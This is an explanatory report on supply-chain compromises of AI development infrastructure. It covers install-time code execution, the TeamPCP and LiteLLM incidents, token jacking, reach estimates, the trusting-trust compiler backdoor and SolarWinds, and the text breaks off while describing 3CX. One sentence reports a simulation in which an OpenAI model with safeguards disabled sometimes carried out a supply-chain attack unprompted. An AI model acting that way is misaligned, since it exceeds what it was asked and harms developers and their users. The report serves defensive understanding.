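# Supply-chain compromise of AI development infrastructure: how it spreads, what has happened, and what defends against it

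## What AI developers depend on, and what a supply-chain compromise is

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier they trust. In software, the supplier may be a company that sells a program, a volunteer who maintains a free code library, or an outside firm that runs a system for its customers. AI developers rely on all of these, and also on assets that most software companies do not use, chiefly datasets and trained models. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) identify these assets, and the specialised platforms around them, as the AI supply chain's additions to the ordinary software one. Many developers use the same suppliers, so an attacker who takes over a popular one can reach many of them at once, through channels the developers opened deliberately.

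### What counts as a supply-chain compromise

ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, defines a supply-chain attack as a combination of at least two attacks. The first compromises a supplier, and the second uses that supplier to attack a customer, who may in turn supply others. Under this definition, an incident that lacks either attack is probably not a supply-chain attack. An ordinary break-in involves only one attack, in which the attackers enter their target through its own weak passwords or unpatched servers.

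Accidental flaws cause more confusion, because they too can expose thousands of organisations through one product. For three years, a group of attackers broke into French IT providers through outdated copies of monitoring software from the company Centreon, and at least one headline called this a supply-chain attack. ENISA disagreed, because nobody had broken into Centreon or planted the flaw. ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), a fact sheet from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, makes a similar distinction. Its broad category of "software-enabled" attacks includes the exploitation of vulnerabilities, such as the flaw in the logging library Log4j. Within that category, it reserves the term "software supply chain attack" for deliberate acts against the making and delivery of the software itself. The distinction matters in practice because updating quickly protects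 customers from an accidental flaw but makes them the first to receive a malicious update.

Agencies disagree about what counts as a supply-chain attack. In 2018 researchers found twelve malicious libraries on PyPI, the public service from which Python developers install code, under names such as "diango" and "djago" that imitated the popular "django". *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), guidance from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, gives this as an example of a supply-chain attack. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, also includes look-alike names. ENISA excludes such cases because the attackers compromised neither an existing package nor the service that distributed it. CISA excludes "trusted relationship" attacks, in which intruders enter a less secure outside firm and use its standing connection to the real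 target. Counts of supply-chain attacks are therefore comparable only if they include the same kinds of attack.

The broader definition of supply-chain compromise is more useful for an AI company, because a thief can do the same damage with a stolen cloud key whether they got it through a look-alike package, a poisoned update or a contractor's account.

### Three routes in

Attackers can get in through a trusted update, a new version of a product the customer already runs. In the 2020 SolarWinds case, according to CISA, intruders reached the IT-management company's build server, and customers installed a backdoor with a routine update. CISA says this route is attractive because many commercial software products request high privileges on the customer's machines and many communicate frequently with the vendor's network.

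A shared component is code, often free, that many programs rely on. In early 2026, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call models from many providers. The release stole cloud credentials from the machines that ran it.

The remaining route is a managed service, which an outside company runs and which holds a customer's data or has access to its systems. In July 2021 the criminal group REvil used Kaseya, a supplier of IT-management tools, to spread ransomware to the customers of managed service providers. The routes overlap because a poisoned component usually arrives as a new version of something the victim already trusted.

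### One installation, step by step

An ordinary installation shows how much trust an attacker can exploit through a shared component. Suppose a developer wants to install a Python library on her laptop. The library comes as a package, which is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. She fetches it with pip, Python's standard installer, by typing "pip install" and the package's name.

pip looks up that name in a package registry, a public service from which developers install packages. PyPI is the registry for Python, and npm is the one for JavaScript. The registry returns the versions that the package's owners have released. In effect an owner is anyone who holds a publishing credential, a token or account that allows its holder to release a new version. A thief with a stolen token can release one too, and pip will handle it like any other.

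Then pip chooses a version. If the developer named none, it normally takes the newest one compatible with the other packages she requested. She can prevent this by pinning, which means fixing a package to one exact version, ideally by its cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the contents change). Without a pin, she is at risk throughout the exposure window, the time between the release of a malicious version and its removal. Some publishers also attach provenance, a signed record of the source code and build system that produced a file, which developers can check before installing.

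Most packages have dependencies, which are other pieces of software they need in order to run. A dependency of a dependency is called a transitive dependency. *Dependency Resolution*, a page in the manual for the installer pip, gives the example of a package called "tea", which needs "spoon", "hot-water" and "tea-leaves". Each of those may need further packages, and pip continues until it has found everything required. It cannot work out the full list in advance, because it has to download packages to find out what they need. If two requirements conflict, it backtracks and tries another version. A developer who asks for one package may therefore receive dozens, from people she has never heard of.

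Downloaded files are harmless until something runs them, which can happen before a package is installed. Some Python packages come ready-built, but others come as source distributions, which the user's machine has to build. According to pip's *More on Dependency Resolution*, the installer must build a source distribution just to learn its dependencies. Building usually runs code that the package's author wrote, so a stranger's code can run while pip is still working out what to install. In principle, that code can even come from a version that pip then rejects. npm packages may carry scripts that run just before or just after installation. MITRE lists these scripts and the Python build file setup.py among the hooks that defenders should watch.

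A ready-built Python package has no build step on the user's machine, but once installed, it can run code each time a developer starts Python in that environment, even if her own code never mentions the package. It can do this by including a .pth file, which Python reads at startup. Python's *bpo-33944* (2019), a documentation note, explains that an executable line in such a file runs at every startup. Newer documentation, copied in Chromium's source code, adds that the line runs whether or not the program will use the module in question. The same text describes a second kind of startup file that behaves the same way and an option that disables the mechanism.

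Code that runs this way generally has the permissions of the person who typed the command. On a laptop, it can usually read her files and session settings without exploiting any flaw in the laptop or in pip. These may include keys for logging in to remote servers, credentials for cloud accounts, tokens for her company's code-hosting site, API keys for a model provider, and the source code she is working on.

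The same command also runs automatically in build pipelines (often called CI/CD), the systems that test, build and publish software. Many pipelines install their dependencies afresh on each run. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that pipelines hold credentials to package registries, to the stores where companies keep models and packaged software environments, and to the clusters of machines that serve customers. These credentials can be more useful to a thief than those on a laptop, because a publishing credential from one pipeline allows the thief to release the next malicious package under another supplier's name.

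Pipelines also have their own dependencies. Many use GitHub Actions, ready-made steps that other people publish on the code-hosting service GitHub. Actions often rely on other actions, and MITRE warns that an attacker who compromises a single action may infect many code repositories.

### The AI stack in four layers

Cesarano and Monperrus of KTH Royal Institute of Technology divide the software behind an AI system into four layers: data acquisition, training, inference, and a substrate that the other three share. What an intruder could find in each layer depends largely on what its software handles.

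Data acquisition covers collecting, cleaning and labelling data. Its software includes Apache Kafka, which moves streams of records between systems, and Label Studio, which people use to label raw examples. An intruder here would find training data, some of it private or licensed, and human judgements that were expensive to collect. This layer also collects logs of users' requests and models' outputs from deployed systems, and feeds some of them back into training. An intruder who could read those logs would learn what customers ask. Write access to the datasets is worse, because it would let an intruder change what later models learn.

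Training turns datasets into model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, which developers save in files called checkpoints. Frameworks such as PyTorch do the calculations, using NVIDIA's libraries to spread the work over many graphics chips, and trackers such as MLflow record each run's settings and results. The weights are the obvious target for thieves, because whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it. Training code and records of past runs would also be worth stealing, at least to a competitor.

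Only a small number of organisations train large models from scratch. Others start from an existing checkpoint, often downloaded from a model hub, a service such as Hugging Face that hosts model files and datasets. Nguyen and colleagues counted 687,653 models on Hugging Face in January 2025 that had at least one download and one "like". A downloaded checkpoint is a dependency, much as a package is, but nobody can verify it by repeating the training and comparing the files, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights.

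Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. In this layer, a serving engine such as vLLM executes the model, LangChain links prompts with calls to outside tools, and guardrail software filters the model's output. An intruder could expect to find keys for model providers, databases and any tools the model may call, as well as live customer traffic. If the company serves its own model, the weights are here too, because the serving machine has to load them.

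The shared substrate consists of build pipelines, the software that packages and runs programs on clusters of machines, and the monitoring systems that collect their logs. This layer holds publishing credentials and may also hold the signing keys and certificates that a company uses to prove that software came from it. ODNI warns that attackers can steal such keys, and a stolen key lets them sign their own code in the company's name. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this the layer with the longest reach. One pipeline may publish Python packages, build software environments, export checkpoints and deploy the configuration of live services, so an intruder who controls it can affect every other layer without attacking anything specific to AI.

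### How large the stack is

Cesarano and Monperrus measured the software that AI systems depend on by assembling a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. They listed the jobs that an AI system needs software to do, such as orchestrating training runs or storing models, and had a large language model propose projects for each job, with references. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering blog or a system paper, documented its use in production. They then checked that each job had at least one project and fixed each project to a released version.

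They then used the package managers of six programming ecosystems to identify what each project in the stack requires. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, an average of about 97 each. Including the dependencies of those dependencies, and so on, brings the total to 11,508 packages. The projects themselves contain 82.6 million lines of code, excluding comments, blank lines, and generated or copied-in files. Their dependencies add another 309 million, for a total of roughly 392 million. Operators who choose these projects therefore also take in nearly four lines of dependency code they did not choose for every line in the projects themselves. The shared substrate accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines and for most of the transitive dependencies.

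The figures show the scale of the problem, but they are not an inventory of any one company's software. The stack is a composite, and a given developer may use only part of it or different tools altogether. Line counts are also a poor measure of danger, since an attacker needs only one widely installed package that few people monitor. The count is too low in other respects. Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies for C and C++ components, and their map of links between projects omits connections that exist only while the software runs, such as those to graphics drivers. Every project in the stack is open source, so the measurement also leaves out the commercial suppliers that AI developers rely on: cloud platforms, labelling contractors and companies that sell access to models.

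## The threat model: who attacks, what they want, and how far one compromise reaches

Attackers who get into that stack use their access differently depending on who they are. Those who want money usually exploit it within hours or days, and victims notice. Spies may try to stay hidden for months. *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), covers opportunists, insiders, criminal groups, hacktivists and state-sponsored groups. Most of the public evidence about attacks on AI software concerns criminals.

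### Who attacks

Much of that evidence comes from a single criminal group, TeamPCP, which emerged in late 2025. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia*, describes its method as a cycle. The group breaks into the network of a popular tool's developers and hides malware in the tool. Other developers install it, and the malware steals their credentials. Some of those credentials let the group publish malicious versions of the victims' own tools. In *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), the FBI names four of the tools: the security scanners Trivy and KICS, a library from the communications company Telnyx, and LiteLLM. Only LiteLLM is an AI tool, which suggests that TeamPCP targeted developers in general and reached AI companies because they use the same software as other developers.

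TeamPCP appears to be a loose alliance. Austin Larsen of Google's Threat Intelligence Group told Krebs that it was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" with one clear centre of gravity. The group also recruits in public. In May 2026, after someone published the source code of a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that the group used, TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest supply-chain attack carried out with it, measured by the weekly and monthly downloads of the compromised packages. The security firm Dataminr, quoted by Krebs, said the group also intended to buy any useful access that contestants obtained, and would pay far more than the prize.

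Researchers disagree about how much of this TeamPCP invented. Krebs credits it with Shai-Hulud, the worm that spread through npm in 2025. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido sees no sign that TeamPCP was behind the original worm, which it later copied, and says the worm's author remains unknown (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, 2026). He thinks the group was not especially sophisticated but was good at quickly turning public exploits and other people's ideas into working attacks. If he is right, arresting TeamPCP's members would leave the worm's author at large.

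Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, on 26 August 2026. The men face 14 charges between them. Police allege that both were "principal participants" whom the syndicate paid in cryptocurrency (Martin, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, 2026). At the press conference, an FBI representative called the younger man the group's alleged leader, while the Australian commander would say only that police allege both men were members (transcript in ramimac.me, *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). Krebs calls the younger man the group's self-described spokesperson. The court set the next hearing for 18 September (Computer Crime Research Center, *Australian Police Arrest Two Alleged Members of TeamPCP Hacking Group*, 2026).

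These were the first arrests in the case, and the FBI said it was investigating other people in several countries. Less than two months later, an attacker whom nobody has publicly identified compromised LiteLLM again.

North Korean groups also attack open-source software. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon blames one of them for the recent surge in such attacks, although TeamPCP's record makes it unlikely that any one group accounts for the whole surge. At least one such attack hit software for building AI systems. In June 2026 someone compromised npm packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. A bulletin from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) attributes the compromise to the North Korean group Sapphire Sleet, but the attribution is second-hand, citing Microsoft. The bulletin tells victims to replace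 their cryptocurrency wallet keys as well as their cloud credentials, which fits a group known for stealing cryptocurrency. Sapphire Sleet can also be patient. Microsoft has described its operators posing as investors and recruiters to win over individual targets.

State espionage services can wait longer than other attackers. The US government attributed the SolarWinds compromise to Russia's foreign intelligence service, whose operators exploited only a small fraction of the customers who had installed their backdoor. Whoever planted the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, spent more than two years earning its maintainer's trust. Some researchers suspect a state, but nobody has publicly identified the culprit. Neither operation singled out AI developers, but the fear is that attackers would consider a leading AI model worth as much effort.

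An insider at a supplier may already hold the publishing credential that an outsider would have to steal. US prosecutors charged a Google engineer in 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems, and a jury convicted him in January 2026, but he worked for an AI developer rather than one of its suppliers. LiteLLM attributes its two compromises in 2026 to stolen or exposed credentials and describes no disloyal employee.

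AI agents may also become attackers. In a simulation that the UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026, an OpenAI model with its cyber safeguards switched off sometimes carried out a supply-chain attack without being asked to.

### What they want

Attackers usually steal credentials first, because they can sell them or use them for almost any other purpose. The FBI lists cloud access tokens, keys for logging in to remote servers, and secrets from Kubernetes, a system that runs software across clusters of machines. TeamPCP also extorted victims by naming them on a public website and threatening to release their data. Credential theft from AI developers is well documented. TeamPCP's "Mini Shai-Hulud" campaign affected two OpenAI employees, according to Paganini (2026, *FBI*), and Help Net Security names the French developer Mistral AI among the group's alleged targets.

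A malicious package can disappear within minutes, but the credentials it copied can work for weeks or months unless their owners replace them, according to the security firm CloudSEK, quoted in Business Standard (2026). The FBI expects that, long after the original break-ins, other criminals will use what TeamPCP stole.

Thieves can now sell stolen access to AI services, a practice known as token jacking. A developer's program identifies itself to an AI provider with an API key, and the provider charges the key's owner for the text it processes, measured in fragments called tokens. Many providers set no spending limit and send the bill at the end of a cycle, so a thief can run up a large debt before the owner sees it. Unit 42, the threat-research and incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, found that stolen keys often go to grey-market resellers called transfer stations.

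A customer buys credits from a transfer station, often through a Chinese-language marketplace such as Taobao, and sends requests to the station's server. The server forwards each request to an AI provider, rotating through a pool of keys. The provider answers and bills whoever owns the key. Unit 42 says many customers are developers looking for a bargain. It warns that rival states could also use these services to train their own models on the answers, but gives no example.

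In some cases Unit 42 handled, resellers used accidentally exposed credentials within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Business Standard's account of the same research refers to "millions of dollars", which is more than Unit 42's text supports. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000, and the largest may be one of Unit 42's cases. Both companies sell protection against this kind of theft. Neither gives a total number of cases, so their figures show how expensive token jacking can be but not how common it is.

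The damage depends partly on the stolen account's permissions. A thief with a privileged developer account can create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off the alerts that would reveal the theft.

Unit 42 says attackers have recently begun to collect AI keys through poisoned npm packages. The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM is more direct evidence that supply-chain attackers want AI access, though it does not prove that anyone resold it. Within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could reach (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers who openly advertise stolen login sessions with software that checks whether they still work. It also found sellers exploiting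 free trials, so cheap access does not always come from stolen keys.

Theft of model weights through a supplier remains a fear. The FBI and the Australian police mention stolen credentials and data in their accounts of TeamPCP, but no weights. Police estimate that the group took at least 300 gigabytes from all its victims, and the weights of one large model can exceed that. But the estimate is a minimum, and officers were still examining 100 terabytes seized from a single address. Training secrets would be easier to steal, because a description of how a company trains its models may fit in a short document, and staff and contractors need to read it. An attacker with stolen credentials from an AI developer's employee could take weights or training secrets if that employee has access to them.

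Every attack of this kind involves tampering with software, and the FBI says TeamPCP also installed backdoors that gave it lasting access. More alarmingly, an attacker might use a supplier to alter a model or its training data so that the finished system misbehaves. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI assistant for electricity-grid operators that recommends an unsafe switching action after someone corrupts its manuals or a model update.

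Disruption can be deliberate, as when REvil used Kaseya to spread ransomware. The Australian commander said TeamPCP could have used its access in the same way. But attackers who want to keep stealing have good reason to keep the victim's systems running, and the disruption in the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM was a mistake. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that a bug made the malware launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, and the crashes exposed the attack.

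### How many installations one malicious release reaches

Counts of malicious packages reveal little about how far an attack can spread. The security company Kaspersky detected 19,484 of them in 2025, up 37 per cent on the year before, according to Business Standard, but a package that nobody installs adds as much to that total as a backdoored LiteLLM. A rough formula for the reach of one release is more useful:

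**malicious installs = download rate × exposure window × share of installs that take the newest version**

KPMG's *AI's Emerging Threat* put LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, which works out to about 2,200 a minute. In October 2026 the malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours, during which developers and their pipelines would normally have downloaded LiteLLM about 264,000 times. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version, or roughly 19 per cent of that number. For the March attack, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 46,996 downloads of two malicious versions in 46 minutes.

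| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure window | 46 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Expected downloads of all versions | about 101,000 | about 264,000 |
| Malicious downloads counted | 46,996 | about 49,000 |
| Implied share taking the malicious version | about 46% | about 19% |

After March, more developers may have pinned their dependencies or waited before updating, but this calculation cannot prove it. The implied share is what remains after the other numbers go into the formula, so any error in them changes it. A monthly average doesn't show how installs vary by time of day, and LiteLLM's popularity may have changed between the attacks. The calculation does show that assuming every install takes the newest version would have overstated the October total about fivefold.

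FutureSearch examined the last factor differently, by checking the 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054, or 88 per cent, had version rules that allowed the March releases. This is much higher than the 46 per cent in the table, partly because it counts packages and not downloads. A package's rules may also allow a version that is never installed, for instance because the developer has pinned LiteLLM separately. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes one deployment path that pins its dependencies and did not rely on the malicious packages, so the share was zero for people who used it.

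Attackers determine the download rate by choosing which package to compromise, which is why TeamPCP's contest rewarded popularity. Defenders can do more about the other two factors. At October's average of about 400 downloads a minute, removing the release after 46 minutes would have cut total malicious downloads from 49,000 to about 19,000.

Even an accurate download count can overstate or understate the number of victims. It can be too high because one company's build pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and because security researchers and mirror sites (which keep copies of a registry) download packages without running them. Some machines that run the malware also hold no useful credentials, or cannot connect to the internet to send them out. The count can be too low because a company may download a package once and distribute it internally to many machines.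 Martin reports that the October attack "is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users", but also that no organisation has publicly confirmed a breach linked to it.

Estimates of how many organisations were affected need similar care. Krebs, citing CloudSEK, says the March attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. But CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) describes that figure, and its estimate of about 434,000 build pipelines, as reconstructed exposure, and says the numbers do not show that malicious code ran in every pipeline. Police say more than 1,000 organisations were "potentially compromised" in the whole TeamPCP campaign.

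### When one compromise leads to the next

The reach formula covers a single release. If the malware steals publishing credentials, each infected machine may lead to further malicious releases, and the attack can grow as an epidemic does. Epidemiologists describe this with a number called R, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. For malicious packages,

**R = a × b × c**

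where *a* is the number of publishing credentials stolen per infected machine, *b* is the number of packages that each credential can publish, and *c* is the number of machines that each malicious release infects. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and dies out if it stays below 1.

Suppose, for example, that one infected machine in a hundred yields a publishing credential, each credential controls five packages, and each malicious release infects 100 machines. Then R = 0.01 × 5 × 100 = 5. An attack that begins with 100 infected machines reaches 500 more in the next round, then 2,500, then 12,500.

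If registries removed malicious releases ten times faster, *c* would fall from 100 to 10 and R to 0.5, because in the reach formula a tenfold shorter window means a tenth of the installs. The same 100 machines would lead to 50 more, then 25, and the attack would die out after infecting about 200 in all. Cutting the number of credentials on each machine tenfold would have the same effect, even if registries were no faster.

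Real attacks are less regular than the formula, which treats every infection as new. As a worm spreads, it increasingly reaches machines it has already infected and credentials that their owners have revoked. R also doesn't measure speed. A worm may complete a round in minutes, while a person who picks the best stolen credentials by hand may take days.

Machines also differ widely from the average. Most developers' laptops may hold no publishing credential, while one build pipeline holds the credentials for a package that millions of machines install. An attack with a low average R can therefore fade for several rounds and then spread widely when it reaches such a pipeline. LiteLLM's March compromise may have begun this way. The project suspects a link to the earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, in which attackers reportedly stole the credentials they needed.

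Public reports rarely contain enough information to calculate R. For example, Help Net Security says that the September 2025 Shai-Hulud worm compromised more than 180 npm packages, but without the number of infected machines, we cannot tell from that figure how fast the worm was spreading or how close it came to dying out.

### How much depends on a few packages and people

The best-known measurement of this concentration, *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), is now old. It mapped npm's packages, the dependencies between them and the accounts that could publish them. It found that installing an average package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. More than 100,000 packages depended, directly or indirectly, on some popular packages, and 20 maintainer accounts could reach more than half of the registry.

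Those figures describe npm in 2018, and they measure potential reach, because a malicious release affects only the dependent packages whose version rules allow it. FutureSearch's 88 per cent suggests that version rules protected few of LiteLLM's dependents. The npm study also gave obscure and popular packages the same weight, so reaching half of the registry does not mean reaching half of the world's installations.

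Newer figures for AI software measure the popularity of individual tools more than the influence of individual maintainers. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM was present in 36 per cent of cloud environments in its data. A company may be counted because of a single forgotten test machine, and the figure leaves out developers' laptops. FutureSearch's count of 2,337 dependent packages covers only those that name LiteLLM directly, so it misses any that receive it through another package.

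An attacker needs few credentials to reach all those users, which neither figure reflects. LiteLLM accidentally published a key in May and never revoked it. In October, the attacker used that key to obtain an access token that controlled every LiteLLM repository on GitHub. In terms of the spread formula, that one token covered the project's entire code base, though other security controls also failed before the malicious version reached PyPI.

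## Compromised vendor updates: SolarWinds and related cases

Customers usually run a file that a compiler produces from a program's source code. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed that this file can contain a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source, so reading the source is not enough to establish that the program is safe.

### A backdoor that the source code does not show

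Thompson's example was the C compiler, which was itself written in C. Each new version had to be compiled with an existing one, so the compiler could contain information that its source code no longer spelled out.

His harmless example was the vertical tab, which C programmers write as "\v". To add it to the language, he first had to state in the compiler's source that the character's code number is 11. After compiling and installing that version, he could replace the number in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already contained the number and copied it into every later version.

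Thompson then used the same trick with two pieces of malicious code. The first recognised the source of Unix's login program and compiled it to accept a password of Thompson's choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon have noticed this code, so he added a second piece, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces whenever someone compiled it. He compiled the altered source once, installed the result, and removed the malicious code from the source. After that, compiling the clean source with the installed compiler produced another corrupt compiler, which added the backdoor whenever it compiled the login program.

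Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The argument holds because a review of source code examines only what goes into the build, and whoever controls the build tools can change what comes out. He could have used any program that handles other programs instead of a compiler. He expected such tampering to be harder to detect at lower levels, and hardest in microcode, the instructions built into a processor. He credited the idea to an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an earlier operating system. Defenders can still detect such tampering by rebuilding a program independently and comparing the results.

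### SolarWinds, step by step

The intruders at SolarWinds wanted to alter Orion, a product that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks, and found a simpler way to do it than corrupting a compiler.

The intruders were inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to the company's chief executive, cited in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. SolarWinds had at first put the start much later, and the timeline in its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) begins in September 2019. Its *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* (May 2021) reports that the intruders had used stolen credentials to study its development systems and email for at least nine months before October 2019.

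How the intruders got in remains uncertain. SolarWinds listed three likely methods: a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or deception of an employee. It ruled out a known flaw it had failed to patch. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued the company in 2023, alleged in a passage quoted by TechTarget that "the earliest confirmed access was through a VPN vulnerability". A VPN lets staff connect to the company network from outside. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* adds that the intruders used stolen credentials and a device that the company did not manage. These accounts may be compatible if the VPN's weakness was accepting such devices rather than lacking a patch. No trial settled the matter. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC announced that it was dropping the case with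 prejudice, which means it cannot sue again on the same claims.

In October 2019 (November, according to American Banker), the intruders inserted harmless code into an Orion release to test whether anyone would notice. Nobody did, and they inserted a backdoor the following February.

CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, explains in *SUNSPOT* how the intruders inserted the backdoor. It found a tool on the build server that checked every second whether a software build had started. When the server began to build Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, and restored the original after the build finished. The tool also verified that the file was the one its makers expected, because a mismatch could have made the build fail, and SolarWinds' developers would have looked for the cause. For the same reason, the intruders suppressed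 warnings that their code might have produced.

The company's source code repository therefore stayed clean, and a developer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The compiler also worked correctly, but it was compiling a file that nobody at SolarWinds had written.

SolarWinds then signed the result. A digital signature lets a customer's computer check that a file came from a particular company and that nobody has altered it since signing. The intruders had inserted the backdoor before SolarWinds signed the file, so the signature was genuine and covered the backdoor too. According to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain* (2020), SolarWinds signed the malicious updates from March to May 2020. Customers could download them from late March to early June, and their own administrators installed them. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds'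 build system.

The backdoor stayed inactive for its first 12 to 14 days on a customer's server, so a customer who ran each update on a test machine for a week would have seen nothing unusual. It also checked for antivirus and analysis tools before becoming active, and it disguised its traffic as the usage data that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

The backdoor then contacted an internet address that the attackers controlled, with the name of the victim's network encoded in the request. This let the attackers see who had installed the update and decide whether to pursue them. Depending on the reply, the backdoor either continued or shut down permanently. The attackers installed more malware in the organisations they chose and collected ordinary login credentials. Once they could log in like employees, they often removed the backdoor, which left less for investigators to find.

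One of those organisations was FireEye, a security company. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, said in his *Prepared Statement* (2021) to two committees of the US House of Representatives that his staff followed up a minor alert in late November 2020. Someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out, but the employee had not registered one. More than 100 people investigated. After exhausting nearly every other lead, they took apart the entire Orion platform and found the backdoor. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day. It then worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to activate a shutdown mechanism in the backdoor, but this did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network.

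When SolarWinds looked back through its support records, it found two earlier customer reports that may have been signs of the backdoor. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but none of them found the cause. FireEye found the backdoor more than eight months after the first malicious release, and its clue was a suspicious phone registration. No routine check of the update had detected the backdoor.

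### Why 18,000 downloads led to about 100 intrusions

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a malicious version of Orion. SolarWinds estimates that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 of them. The company complained that journalists had mistakenly reported 18,000 as the number of victims.

Some customers never installed the update they downloaded. Others installed it on a server without internet access, so the backdoor could not contact the attackers. But most of the customers who weren't exploited seem to have escaped because the attackers chose not to pursue them. SolarWinds examined a sample of internet address lookups and concluded that even among servers with internet access, only a very small proportion had exchanged traffic with the attackers' command server. GAO says the exploited customers were those of high intelligence value.

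SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low estimate, but the US government's estimate was similar. A *Joint Statement* by CISA and three other US agencies (2021) gave "a much smaller number" than 18,000, and the government later counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek. Initial reports had suggested more than 250 organisations. The government's total is slightly above SolarWinds' limit of 100, perhaps because the attackers reached some victims without using Orion. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* says the agency was investigating other ways in.

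Limiting the number of intrusions made sense for spies, because each one takes skilled operators' time and gives another set of defenders a chance to notice. A single alert at FireEye was enough to expose the whole operation. But the customers the attackers left alone still had to deal with the backdoor. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or switch off affected Orion products, and agencies had to search their networks for signs of intrusion. GAO points out that the attackers could have used the same access for far more destructive operations.

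### NotPetya: damage beyond the target

The attackers behind the earlier NotPetya malware did not select their victims. In 2017, they took control of the update system for M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program that many companies use to file taxes there. The US and British governments later identified the attackers as Russian military intelligence. On 27 June they used the update system to release NotPetya, which scrambled the contents of computers and displayed a ransom demand. Paying was useless because the attackers had no working way to restore the data.

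The update delivered NotPetya only to M.E.Doc's users, but the malware then spread by itself through each victim's internal network, using stolen passwords and a flaw in Windows. A multinational company with a small office in Ukraine could lose its systems on other continents. Victims included companies in Russia, the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and the American drug company Merck, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

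The reach formula would have left out most of this damage, because most of the machines that NotPetya destroyed outside Ukraine had probably never run M.E.Doc. For a company with offices in many countries, the damage depended far more on how freely its computers could connect to one another than on how many of them ran M.E.Doc.

### Codecov: a build tool that leaked its users' secrets

Codecov measures how much of a program's code its tests run. In 2021, its customers commonly ran a small Codecov script in their build pipelines, and many of those pipelines downloaded the script each time they ran. An attacker found a credential that Codecov had accidentally left in one of its published container images and used it to alter the script on Codecov's server.

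The altered script still worked, but it also sent the attacker the pipeline's environment variables. These are the settings a pipeline passes to the programs it runs, and they often include passwords and access tokens. The script did this intermittently from 31 January to 1 April. It ended because a customer noticed that the cryptographic hash of the downloaded script differed from the one Codecov had published.

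The attacker could collect a pipeline's secrets by running code inside it, without putting malicious code into any customer's product. Some of those secrets protected other companies' customers. HashiCorp, which makes widely used tools for managing cloud servers, discovered that the private key it used to sign its releases was among the exposed credentials. Anyone with that key could have signed malicious software in HashiCorp's name. The company found no evidence that anyone had done so, and replaced the key.

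### 3CX: one compromised update leads to another

3CX makes an internet phone system. In March 2023, it distributed signed desktop apps for Windows and Mac that contained malware. Antivirus programs flagged the Windows version, but some customers assumed the alerts were false alarms because the app came from 3CX.

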